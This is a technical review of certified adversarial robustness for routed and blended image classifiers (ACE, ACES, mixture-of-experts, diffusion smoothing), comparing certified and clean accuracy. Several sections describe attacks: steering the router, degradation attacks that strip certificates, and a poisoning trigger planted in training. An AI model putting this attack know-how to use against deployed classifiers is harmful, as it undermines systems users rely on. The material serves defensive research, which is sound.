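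If every expert is certified to predict the same class, so is the mixture, whatever the gate does. The proof has to bound the gate only when some expert could return a different class.

*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) applies blending to mixture-of-experts networks. It mixes two models with a weight between 0.5 and 1, and its robustness bound depends on the margin and on the Lipschitz constants of the experts and the gate. Like other Lipschitz certificates, this bound is of little use for ordinary networks, because the Lipschitz constants that can be proved for them are too large.

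Large mixture-of-experts networks usually save computation by running only the k experts with the highest gate scores. With this hard top-k gating, when two experts are tied for kth place, an arbitrarily small perturbation can replace one with the other and make the output jump. If k = 1 and the tied experts have margins of 4 and −1, the output margin jumps between those values, so the network has no finite Lipschitz constant. A certificate then has to show that no such switch occurs within the perturbation ball, or account for every expert that could be selected there.

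*CertMoE* (2026), a method for large language models, takes the second approach, using randomized smoothing. At each layer, it certifies that the experts selected for a perturbed input stay within a fixed pool of top-ranked experts for the original input. It then certifies the answer of the subnetwork formed from these pools. The overall radius, measured as the number of input positions that differ, is the smallest of the layers' routing radii and the subnetwork's radius. Using a pool is less strict than requiring the same experts, since the selection can change within the pool.

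Each layer's certificate may fail with probability α and the subnetwork's with probability δ, so for N layers the total failure probability is at most Nα + δ. With 32 layers and both probabilities at 0.1%, this bound is 3.3%. Keeping it at 0.1% would require a failure probability of about 0.003% for each certificate. The theorem guarantees the subnetwork's answer, but for the original network it guarantees only that the experts it activates stay inside the pools.

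### Blending compared with hard routing

When the accurate model puts all its probability on one class, as in MixedNUTS, a blend becomes a hard router. It returns the robust model's class if the robust model's margin over the accurate model's class is at least (1 − a)/a, and the accurate model's class otherwise. With two classes, this is the same rule as the entropy router in ACE. A weight of a = 0.8 corresponds to an entropy threshold of 0.66, and as a rises from 0.5 to 1, the threshold rises from 0 to ln 2.

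The certificates then also coincide. In the earlier two-class example, an entropy threshold of 0.4 reduced the certification network's radius from 0.3 to 0.12, while a blend with a = 0.8 keeps a radius of 0.25. The blend keeps more only because its threshold is looser, and an entropy router set to 0.66 would keep the same radius. The looser threshold also means the accurate model can correct fewer mistakes.

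With more classes, or with a separate selection network, the designs differ in what they have to prove.

| Design | What the proof must show throughout the ball | How a robust answer loses its certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard routing | The router always selects the certification network, whose answer is constant | The router selects the core network or might switch to it |
| Blend with a fixed weight | The robust model's margin is at least (1 − a)/a | The robust model is right but not confident enough |
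| Blend with a learned weight | The same, for the lowest weight allowed or proven | The lowest weight demands too large a margin |
| Mixture with a smooth gate | The weighted margin stays positive as experts and weights change | The experts disagree and the gate is sensitive |
| Mixture with top-k gating | The selected experts stay in a known set, and the answer is constant | The gate scores are nearly tied |

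A fixed blend is the easiest of these to certify because it needs no proof about a router and works with any accurate model. But the robust model has to be both correct and confident over the whole ball. A separate selection network avoids this requirement because it can learn to recognise images on which the certification network has a small but provable margin. The system keeps those certificates if the selection network's choice can also be proven. Bai and colleagues compare the certified accuracy of their blends with that of single smoothed networks, not with ACE or ACES, so their results don't show which design has higher certified accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

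## What does a routed system guarantee, and what can an attacker still do?

Each certificate from a routed system covers one picture, one norm and one radius. It guarantees that the whole system, including the router, returns the same class for every picture within that radius. That class may still be wrong, and the certificate doesn't cover changes that look small to a person but are large in the chosen norm, such as a slight rotation.

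### Certificates for pictures that may already be altered

Experimenters certify clean test images, but a deployed system must certify whatever image arrives, even if an attacker has already altered it. The certificate is still useful because distance is symmetric. If the attacker moved the image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the image that arrived. A certificate at radius ε therefore covers the original too, so the original would have received the same answer and the image that arrived is not an adversarial example. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) state this as a theorem.

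Suppose ACES returns "cat" with a radius of 0.8, and the user assumes that attackers can move a picture by at most 0.5. Then the system would also have labeled the original picture "cat", and would have sent it to the same network, because the certificate covers the router's choice. If the radius were 0.3, the user couldn't tell how the system would have labeled the original, which might be 0.5 away. An attacker who can exceed the user's assumed limit might obtain a large certificate for a wrong answer by moving the picture well inside the wrong class's region.

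If the system misclassifies the original, the altered picture can get the same wrong answer and a valid certificate. The certificate doesn't show whether anyone altered the picture. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, warns that today's certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security", especially for users who don't know these details. It also notes that attackers can use certificates as a guide. The radius shows how far they have to move a picture before the answer can change. In ACES, a radius of 0 also shows that the answer has no protection.

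Users only benefit from a certificate if the system computes one for each picture it receives. Mangal and colleagues consider sampling-based certifiers too computationally demanding for this and recommend Lipschitz certificates, because the network's Lipschitz constant can be computed in advance. Horváth and colleagues also give a procedure for ACES that takes less computation and returns the class without a radius, but then the user doesn't know which answers have a guarantee.

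For a whole population of images, certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack within the radius. Mangal and colleagues prove this assuming that images of different classes are at least 2ε apart and that the correct label doesn't change within ε of an image. A test set only estimates this limit. For 500 images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, allows an error of 5.5 points at 95% confidence. ACES's certified accuracy of 28.2% on ImageNet therefore supports a lower limit of about 22.7%. A tighter binomial bound would raise this to about 25%.

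### When the certificate itself is wrong

For smoothed systems, the guarantee also has an error rate. Horváth and colleagues allow a total error probability of 0.1% per image, so they should expect at most 0.5 false certificates among their 500 test images. The chance of any is at most 39%. A service that certified a million images a day could issue up to 1,000 false certificates daily, on average.

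Most of these errors would be tiny. Suppose a class has a true vote share of 90% at σ = 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.64. With 100,000 noisy copies, the chance that the reported radius is too large by more than 0.003 is about one in 100,000. The calculation assumes the system draws new noise after the picture arrives. If attackers could predict the noise, they could design a picture to do well on those particular copies.

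The theorem also describes an ideal system with exact vote shares. The real system estimates them and abstains if the vote is too close. Near the edge of a certified ball, the winning class may have barely more than half the votes. With 100,000 copies, this makes abstention likely only in a very thin layer at the edge. With 100 copies, the winning class needs at least 67 votes. At σ = 0.5, an attacker who moves a picture to within 0.22 of the edge could lower the vote share to 67%, and the system would then abstain about half the time. It would still almost never return a different class.

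Deterministic certificates can fail because computers round numbers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes a search for adversarial examples that rounding errors leave inside the certified radius, where a sound certificate would allow none. The search succeeded in more than half of the attempts against random linear classifiers and in 15% of those against a small MNIST network. These rates apply when the distance between the original input and the adversarial example is also computed with ordinary rounding. The paper proposes using interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards, so that the computed range contains the exact result. A routed system would need this for the proofs of both the router and the certification network.

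### How much clean accuracy has no protection

The table divides the test images by whether the answer is correct and whether it has a certificate. The ACES column uses θ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5.

| Answer on the clean picture | ACE, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | ACES, ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, with a certificate | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| Wrong, with a certificate | at most 9.9% | at most 3.6% |
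| Correct, without a certificate | 62.6% | 51.8% |
| Wrong or missing, without a certificate | up to 9.9% | 16.4% to 20.0% |

The papers don't report how many wrong answers have certificates, but their other figures let us bound the number. ACE is wrong on only 9.9% of pictures, so at most that many can have certificates for wrong answers. ACES provably sends 31.8% of pictures to the certification network at radius 1.0, and 28.2% are certified and correct, so at most 3.6% can be certified and wrong. At least 89% of the certificates are therefore for correct answers. If the operator raises θ to 0.3, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 62%. The true share is probably much higher, because networks tend to have small margins on pictures they misclassify.

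ACE has 90.1% clean accuracy, but 62.6 points of that have no guarantee under attack. Based on the certificates alone, its accuracy under attack could be anywhere from 27.5%, if an attacker could change every uncertified answer, to 90.1%, if no attack worked.

Attacks could tighten the upper bound on ACE's robust accuracy, but eth-sri lists no attack results for ACE. It describes the code's two estimates as approximate lower bounds, and they usually come out too low. They therefore aren't directly comparable with the usual figures for accuracy under attack, which are upper bounds.

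The result would depend heavily on how the core network was trained. ACE's instructions call for adversarial training of the core network, so many of its uncertified answers may stay correct under attack. ACES uses an ordinary EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet. Ordinary networks, like the accurate networks in Bai and colleagues' blends, usually have almost no accuracy left under attack, so most of the 51.8 points in the ACES column would probably disappear too.

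### Steering the router

If the core network classifies a picture, an attacker only has to fool that network without switching the router. If the certification network classifies it but the router's choice isn't certified, the attacker can try to push the picture to the core network. The same perturbation then has to switch the router and fool the core network, and sometimes few perturbations do both, as in the earlier two-pixel example.

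An attacker can also change a picture so that the router sends it to the certification network instead of the core network. If the certification network gets the picture wrong both before and after the change, the attacker only has to change the router's decision and needs no adversarial example for either classifier.

Published accuracies give a lower bound on the share of pictures at risk. If the system classifies a picture correctly but the certification network alone does not, the answer must have come from the core network. These pictures account for the system's extra clean accuracy, so their share is at least the system's clean accuracy minus the certification network's. For ACES on ImageNet at θ = 0.1, this is 80.0% − 57.2% = 22.8%. On CIFAR-10 with Consistency training, it is 14.2% at σ = 0.25 and 42.4% at σ = 1.0, where the certification network is much weaker.

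The figures don't show how many of these pictures an attacker could switch within a given radius. With an entropy router, the attacker would have to make the certification network confident on most noisy copies of a picture. The experiments report how often the router provably selects the certification network, but not how often it provably selects the core network. Proofs that it selects the core network would limit this attack, even though they can't certify the answers.

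A user who accepts only certified answers is safe from steering in either direction if the certified radius is at least as large as the attacker's limit, because the original input would have gone to the same network and received the same class.

Any test of a routed system must let the attacker target the router as well as the networks, as the attacks on Bai and colleagues' learned blend showed. A hard router makes gradient attacks more difficult because it switches abruptly from one network to the other, so an attacker would have to optimize against the router's score or entropy instead.

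### Taking a certificate away

An attacker who can't change a certified answer may still be able to remove its certificate. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, the decision boundary is at 0, and the attacker can move an input by up to 1. An input at 1.2 has a certificate at radius 1. If the attacker moves it to 0.4, the answer stays the same, but the input is now only 0.4 from the boundary, so it no longer has a certificate at radius 1.

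Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, call this a degradation attack and demonstrate it against leading certified defences. They show that any defence that rejects inputs without a certificate is overcautious, because it also rejects altered inputs whose answers the attacker didn't change. A better proof method doesn't solve the problem, since even a perfect certifier would reject the input at 0.4 in the example, which isn't robust at radius 1. Mangal, in *Research Statement*, writes that such attacks can "drastically reduce model utility".

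A certificate at radius 2ε prevents the attack for the same reason as in Blum and colleagues' cascades, which is that a picture moved by up to ε still has a certified radius of at least ε. This holds for Lipschitz certificates and, apart from sampling error, for smoothing. It also holds for a routed system that uses either kind of certificate, because the radii of the router and the certification network both shrink by at most the distance moved.

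Published accuracies at several radii therefore show how many certificates an attacker cannot remove. The table uses the ACES results on ImageNet at θ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5.

| Attacker's limit ε | Certified accuracy at ε | Certified accuracy at 2ε | Certified correct answers at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 33.6% | 32.6% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 32.6% | 28.2% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 30.2% | 23.0% | 24% |

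The last column is an upper limit, because an attacker may not find a direction in which the radius shrinks fast enough. At ε = 1.0, the doubled radius is 2.0, which smoothing with σ = 0.5 cannot certify from 100,000 copies, so every certificate at radius 1.0 could be at risk.

A degradation attack on ACE or ACES removes the certificate at ε but doesn't change the predicted class. In a system that abstains when it has no certificate, the same attack leaves the user with no answer.

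An attacker with access to the training process can remove certificates more reliably. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes how to plant a trigger, a pattern that makes a network lose its certificates on any picture containing it. The attacker either changes the training loss or, with less access, adds poisoned training data. In tests on MNIST, the trigger lowered the share of certified predictions by up to 85 percentage points. The attacker also has to keep accuracy and certified robustness on normal pictures high enough to avoid detection. In a routed system, a similar trigger in the router might send any chosen picture to the core network.

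### Abstaining or falling back on the core network

A system can abstain whenever the certification network can't certify a picture, instead of using a core network. It then needs no router, so it doesn't lose certificates to the router's errors. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, the certification network alone has 42.2% certified accuracy, and ACES at θ = 0.1 has 28.2%. But the abstaining system would answer at most 42.2% of clean pictures correctly, while ACES answers 80.0% correctly.

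If abstaining counts as safe, a smaller certificate may be enough. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced GloRo, builds abstention into the classifier and notes that this is equivalent to answering only when the network has a certificate at radius ε/2. Two pictures within ε of each other then cannot get different answers. If they did, the picture halfway between them would lie inside both certified balls and would need both classes.

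At σ = 0.5, the ImageNet certification network has a certified accuracy of 48.8% at radius 0.5. Under this rule, an attacker who can move those pictures by up to 1.0 could make the system abstain, but not return a wrong class. For the system to keep its answer under every such attack, a picture needs a certificate at 1.5, because it must still have a radius of 0.5 after moving by 1.0. The network achieves this on 34.6% of pictures.

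The half-radius rule doesn't protect a picture that the system would have refused to classify. Suppose that, on the line with its boundary at 0, dogs are to the right and cats to the left, and the original is a dog at 0.1. With ε = 1, the system requires a certified radius of 0.5, so it abstains. If the attacker moves the picture to −0.6, the system answers "cat". Requiring a certified radius of 1 prevents this, because the attacker can move the picture at most 0.9 to the left of the boundary.

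Certified detection uses an even weaker guarantee. The classifier gets an extra output for "reject", and the proof has to show that at every point in the ball, the highest score belongs to either the correct class or "reject". Jonas and Evans use the same idea when they count an ensemble's refusal as safe. This weaker guarantee can cover more images than an ordinary certificate, but an attacker can still force the system to reject them.

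Some abstentions are unnecessary. A fast certifier may fail to certify a picture that is robust. Mangal describes combining fast approximate checks with an exact one, which can decide such cases but takes more computation. Other pictures show two objects, such as a dog and a ball, and either label would be acceptable. Leino and Fredrikson argue in *Relaxing Local Robustness* that these pictures don't need a strict boundary between the two classes, and they propose weaker guarantees for them. A system that accepted either label could label some pictures it would otherwise refuse.

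The system could also use the core network whenever the certification network has no certificate at ε. An attacker could then remove a certificate and fool the core network, as in the unsound cascades, but pictures with a certificate at 2ε would still be safe. Against an attacker limited to 0.5 on ImageNet, this would protect correct answers on 42.2% of pictures, compared with 32.6% for ACES at θ = 0.1. Against an attacker limited to 1.0, it would protect none at σ = 0.5, while ACES protects 28.2%. These figures don't show what the clean accuracy would be.

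Whether to abstain depends on how harmful a wrong answer is and how often attacks occur. On pictures without a correct certified answer, ACE is right about 86% of the time if nobody attacks. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −c. Without attacks, answering those pictures is better than abstaining if c is below about 6.3. If c is 3, answers have to be right more than 75% of the time, so answering is still better if attackers alter fewer than about 13% of those pictures, even if every attack succeeds.

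This favours a core network for tasks such as sorting photographs, where mistakes do little harm and attacks are rare. Abstaining makes more sense when a person can check the refused pictures, since small perturbations rarely fool people. But degradation attacks could give that person too many pictures to check, and a vehicle that has to act immediately may have nobody to ask. If a routed system shows which answers are certified, its users can accept every answer in one task and treat uncertified answers as refusals in another.

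## How far do these systems move the trade-off between certified and clean accuracy?

For a given dataset, norm and radius, each system has one clean accuracy and one certified accuracy. The frontier is the set of these pairs that no available system beats on both. Moving a routed system's threshold changes its clean accuracy, so the useful comparison is between certified accuracies at the same clean accuracy. The comparison also needs a baseline, because two networks can reach some of these pairs without a router.

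### A coin instead of a router

Suppose a system flips a weighted coin for each picture, without looking at the picture, and uses the certification network with probability q and the core network otherwise. If the core network has clean accuracy a, and the certification network has clean accuracy b and certified accuracy c, the system has on average

clean accuracy (1 − q)a + qb and certified accuracy qc.

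As q rises from 0 to 1, these pairs trace the straight line between the two networks. A router is worth building only if it does better than this line.

The coin's guarantee is weaker than a router's. An attacker who alters a picture before the coin flip can't influence how the coin lands, so on average at least a share qc of the answers stays correct. But an attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly will eventually reach the core network. The coin flip also has to be independent of the picture, because if the system computed it from the pixel values, the attacker could choose the outcome.

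In the ImageNet experiments of Horváth and colleagues at σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, the core network has 83.4% clean accuracy and no certificates, and the certification network has 57.2% clean and 42.2% certified accuracy. The coin reaches 80.0% clean accuracy by sending 13% of the images (3.4/26.2) to the certification network, which gives a certified accuracy of about 5.5% (0.13 × 42.2%). A perfect router would keep all 42.2% without losing any clean accuracy. The last column shows how much of the gap between the coin and the perfect router ACES closes.

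| Clean accuracy | Certified, coin | Certified, ACES | Distance covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80.0% | 5.5% | 28.2% | 62% |
| 75.4% | 12.9% | 35.8% | 78% |
| 68.8% | 23.5% | 39.2% | 84% |
| 62.4% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 76% |

The gain comes from finding the images that are easy to certify. At 80.0% clean accuracy, the router sends about 45% of the images to the certification network, more than three times as many as the coin does at the same accuracy. For every 100 images sent there, the coin loses about 26 correct answers and gains 42 correct certified ones, while the router loses about 8 and gains 63. The certification network is confident and usually right on the images the router selects, and the core network would mostly have been right on them too, so the switch reduces clean accuracy only slightly.

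The result is similar on CIFAR-10. At 90.2% clean accuracy, ACES has a certified accuracy of 46.4% at radius 0.5, while choosing randomly between the same two networks would give 21.8%.

Choosing at random between any two systems can achieve, on average, any combination of clean and certified accuracy on the straight line between theirs. A single network that falls below that line therefore isn't worth using on its own, even if neither of the two systems beats it on both measures.

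### Newer single networks

Two training methods from 2026 improve certifiable networks under the ℓ∞ norm using an adversarially trained teacher network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents one of them, CC-Dist, which trains a student of the same architecture to match the teacher's features, the values just before the last layer. CC-Dist compares the teacher's features with a mixture of the student's features under attack and their interval bounds.

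Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use only the teacher's class probabilities. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean picture ‖ student on the attacked picture) + α · (interval loss),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. This gives the student a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, the first term is smallest when the student's margin on the attacked picture is ln 9, or about 2.2. Ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger margin, and Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother. The weight α again trades one accuracy for the other. When they lowered it on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose, and certified accuracy rose too at first but then fell sharply.

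In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a smoothed classifier for the ℓ2 norm entirely from existing networks. A diffusion model, normally used to generate images, removes the noise from each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The later systems that route between noise levels also do this. A diffusion model learns to clean images of the form √α(t)·x + √(1 − α(t))·noise at many steps t, so Carlini and colleagues chose the step at which (1 − α(t))/α(t) equals σ² and multiplied the noisy copy by √α(t).

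The denoiser runs only once per noisy copy of the image. The usual many-step procedure makes sharper pictures, but it invents details that can mislead the classifier. Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the classifier got 60.1% of the images right when the denoiser was trained only for that noise level, and 72.3% when it was a standard diffusion model, which is trained on many levels.

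The table compares these models with MTL-IBP and SortNet. MTL-IBP is the strongest method at the smallest CIFAR-10 radius in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues. SortNet is a specialised network with Lipschitz constant 1, whose results Melis and colleagues quote. The probabilistic certificates come from smoothing.

| Model | Data and radius | Clean | Certified | Test images | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
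| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | 10,000 | deterministic |
| CC-Dist | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 81.55% | 64.60% | 10,000 | deterministic |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 10,000 | deterministic |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | 10,000 | deterministic |
| CC-Dist | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 55.13% | 35.52% | 10,000 | deterministic |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 10,000 | deterministic |
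| MTL-IBP | TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 35.97% | 27.73% | 10,000 | deterministic |
| CC-Dist | TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 43.78% | 27.88% | 10,000 | deterministic |
| AD-CERT | TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 10,000 | deterministic |
| Diffusion and fine-tuned classifier | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.2% | 65.5% | 10,000 | probabilistic |
| Diffusion and classifier | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 1,000 | probabilistic |
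| ACES, θ = 0.1 | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | 80.0% | 28.2% | 500 | probabilistic |

At ℓ∞ radius 2/255, CC-Dist and AD-CERT both beat MTL-IBP on clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, SortNet has far higher certified accuracy than CC-Dist or AD-CERT, and CC-Dist's clean accuracy is only 0.29 points higher than SortNet's. Randomly assigning 99.2% of images to SortNet and the rest to an ordinary seven-layer network would match CC-Dist's clean accuracy and reach 40.1% certified accuracy, so CC-Dist is not on the trade-off frontier at this radius.

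With ordinary training, the seven-layer architecture that CC-Dist uses reaches 47.96% clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, and CC-Dist comes within 4.2 points of that. Most of CC-Dist's mistakes on clean images therefore seem to come from the small architecture, and a larger core network could correct many of them.

### Have they overtaken ACE?

ACE reaches 90.1% clean and 27.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. None of the deterministic networks in the table can match this combination, because none gets much above 80% clean accuracy. But randomly sending each input to either CC-Dist or LaNet, the core network from the ACES experiments with 99.0% clean accuracy, now does better than ACE's trained router did. It reaches about 33% certified accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

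This result depends on the core network. With a core at 97.9%, the coin reaches 31%. With a core at 95.2%, it reaches only 24%, less than ACE. A standard Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 achieves 95.2% in the paper by Carlini and colleagues.

A single smoothed network has also overtaken ACE. An ℓ∞ change of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, so every certificate at ℓ2 radius 0.5 covers it. The fine-tuned diffusion system has 91.2% clean accuracy, slightly above ACE, and its certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 2/255 is therefore at least 65.5%, far above ACE. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that earlier work used the same conversion to reach the best certified ℓ∞ results of its time.

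The conversion stops being useful at larger radii. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and the same system certifies only 35.5% of images even at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. SortNet certifies more than 35.5% at 8/255, with deterministic certificates.

Lipschitz networks for the ℓ2 norm show the same problem. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) compares BRONet, a Lipschitz network, with interval-trained networks on CIFAR-10. BRONet has 81.6% clean accuracy and 70.6% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 36/255, but that radius is much too small to cover all ℓ∞ changes of 2/255. At ℓ2 radius 108/255, which covers ℓ∞ changes up to about 1.95/255, its certified accuracy is 42.5%. An interval-trained network with 79.8% clean accuracy has 62.7% certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. But BRONet does better under ℓ∞ attack at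 2/255 (68.8% against 65.9%), so converting its ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ fails to certify many answers that are probably robust.

A router can add little at small ℓ2 radii, because the LipNeXt network of Hu and colleagues already reaches 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. When they made the network even larger, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

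### Have they overtaken ACES?

On ImageNet at radius 1.0, the diffusion system has 19.9 points more clean accuracy and 12.1 points more certified accuracy than the certification network in ACES. It also beats ACES at θ = 0.2, which has 75.4% clean and 35.8% certified accuracy. ACES at θ = 0.1 has 2.9 points more clean accuracy than the diffusion system, but about half the certified accuracy.

We can compare the diffusion and ACES systems at the same clean accuracy by choosing at random, for each input, between the diffusion system and its own classifier run without noise, which has 88.6% clean accuracy. The table makes this comparison at five radii. For each radius, it uses the best diffusion system among the noise levels tested and an ACES system with about 80% clean accuracy.

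| Radius | Clean accuracy, ACES | Certified, ACES | Certified, diffusion system with coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 80.4% | 41.4% | 71.1% (no coin needed) |
| 1.0 | 80.0% | 28.2% | 40.6% |
| 1.5 | 80.0% | 23.0% | 28.5% |
| 2.0 | 78.4% | 17.6% | 10.5% |
| 3.0 | 78.4% | 12.4% | 4.7% |

At small radii, the newer networks do better than ACES without a router. At radii 2.0 and 3.0, ACES is ahead, although its networks are older and smaller. With a SmoothAdv certification network and θ = 0.4, ACES has 76.8% clean accuracy and 13.4% certified accuracy at radius 3.0, while the diffusion system alone has 60.0% and 13.1%. These radii require σ = 1.0, and Carlini and colleagues suspect that diffusion models fill in the wrong content when the noise is that strong.

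Part of the difference at radius 3.0 comes from the number of noisy copies. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 per ImageNet image, and Horváth and colleagues used 100,000. To certify a radius of 3σ at the usual error probability of 0.1%, the classifier can assign at most 3 of 10,000 copies to another class, or about 100 of 100,000.

ACES also keeps a lead on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, with 26.4% certified accuracy at 89.4% clean accuracy. Choosing at random between the fine-tuned diffusion system and LaNet would give 19.5% certified accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

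The smoothed ensembles show a similar pattern. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, the best ensembles that Carlini and colleagues list have about 44% certified accuracy and 55% to 57% clean accuracy, and both figures are well below the diffusion system's. At radius 3.0, an ensemble trained with DRT has 23.4% certified accuracy, compared with 13.1% for the diffusion system, but its clean accuracy is about ten points lower.

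Later diffusion-based systems haven't clearly improved on 77.1% clean and 54.3% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. *DiffSmooth* (2023) repeats the classification step after denoising, which takes much less computation than repeating the denoising, and reports higher certified robustness than its baselines. The fixed σ = 0.5 classifier of Sun and colleagues has 74.4% clean and 52.4% certified accuracy.

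The uncertified fallback tested by Jeong and Shin had 83.2% clean accuracy, and their cascade had 27.5% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, though in different settings. Choosing at random between the two networks of Carlini and colleagues would give 25.5% certified accuracy at the same clean accuracy. Choosing at random between Jeong and Shin's own ordinary classifier and their basic σ = 0.5 classifier would give only 4%. Their design thus seems to improve a lot on the networks they had, but a random choice between better networks can achieve almost as much.

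### Rebuilding them with current networks

Nobody seems to have published a version of ACE or ACES with current components. Later work has instead routed between noise levels or improved single networks. eth-sri provides code and pretrained models for ACE, and Horváth and colleagues released theirs for ACES, so access isn't the obstacle.

If only the core network in ACES were replaced, its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 still could not exceed 42.2%. Using the diffusion system as the certification network would raise that limit to 54.3%. At 80.0% clean accuracy, a perfect router would then gain at most about 14 points of certified accuracy over the coin, compared with 37 points for the original networks. At 85% clean accuracy, the coin reaches only 17% certified accuracy, so a perfect router could again gain about 37 points. As certifiable networks become more accurate, routers matter mainly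 to users who need almost all of the core network's clean accuracy.

An ACE rebuilt with CC-Dist and LaNet has more room to improve on random routing. At 90.1% clean accuracy, its certified accuracy would be 33% with random routing and at most 64.6% with a perfect router. On CIFAR-10 at the two smaller noise levels, ACES kept roughly four fifths of its certification network's certificates at about this clean accuracy. Keeping the same share here would give about 52% certified accuracy. This is only a guess, because a deterministic proof has to bound the router's output over the whole perturbation ball, while ACES needed only a vote over noisy samples.

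It is also unclear whether an entropy router would work as well with a diffusion system, because the published accuracies don't show whether entropy still separates certifiable images from the rest after denoising. Testing this would take only one new certification run.

### What the comparisons leave out

The diffusion systems in the table use classifiers pretrained on extra images, so their results don't reflect design alone. In a CIFAR-10 test without the extra images, a fine-tuned Wide-ResNet had 85.9% clean accuracy and 63.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 91.2% and 65.5% for the pretrained classifier. Choosing at random between this Wide-ResNet system and LaNet, with the odds set to match ACES's clean accuracy of 90.2%, would give 42.9% certified accuracy, compared with 46.4% for ACES. So on CIFAR-10 at this radius, the newer system's clear lead over ACES depends on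 extra data.

Part of the 15.8-point gain in clean accuracy that Horváth and colleagues report over a single smoothed ResNet-50 comes from using the larger EfficientNet-B7 as the core network. With a second ResNet-50 as the core, ACES still had a higher average certified radius than single networks with the same clean accuracy, especially where clean accuracy was high. Comparing the router with the coin avoids the difference in core size when both use the same two networks.

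Comparison tables can also omit the settings for which a router was designed. Carlini and colleagues follow the common practice of reporting each method's highest certified accuracy. At radius 1.0, they list ACES with 57.2% clean and 42.2% certified accuracy, the result when every image goes to the certification network. Their other ImageNet entries for ACES are also at or near this end of its trade-off curve.

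The computation needed for a certificate differs by several orders of magnitude between systems. A Lipschitz network needs only one evaluation, as Brau and colleagues note. The CIFAR-10 diffusion system processes 825 noisy copies per second on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes, and certifying the whole test set takes two weeks for each noise level.

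On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds "per image" in batches of 32. At that rate, 10,000 copies of a test image would take more than four hours, or about eight minutes if the figure is for a whole batch. ACES took just under three minutes per image with ten times as many copies, on an older consumer graphics card.

Tuning can change the size of a claimed advance. In the original papers, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy on MNIST at ℓ∞ radius 0.3 was 0.52 points higher than that of plain interval training. After Mao and colleagues tuned both methods in the same way, the lead fell to 0.10 points. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it fell only from 10.4 points to 8.4.

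The published figure for CC-Dist is also uncertain. Melis and colleagues retrained it with their own teacher and the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 59.80% instead of the published 64.60%. They acknowledge that more tuning might close part of the gap. With the retrained network, the coin would still beat ACE, but by only about two points. AD-CERT's lead on TinyImageNet also depends on tuning. In the same set of experiments, AD-CERT with one setting left untuned reached 27.68%, below CC-Dist's published 27.88%.

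Small test samples make some comparisons much less certain than others. ACES beats a coin flip between its own two networks by 22.7 points of certified accuracy at 80.0% clean accuracy, and both results come from the same 500 images, so chance can't explain the gain. The comparison with the diffusion system at radius 1.0 is less certain, because a one-point change in clean accuracy shifts the coin flip's certified accuracy by 4.7 points, and the clean accuracies have standard errors of 1.3 and 1.8 points. The coin flip's 40.6% could easily be off by ten points, so its lead over ACES's 28.2% may partly be luck. The result at θ = 0.2 is more certain, because the diffusion system alone leads by 18.5 points of certified accuracy with about the same clean accuracy.

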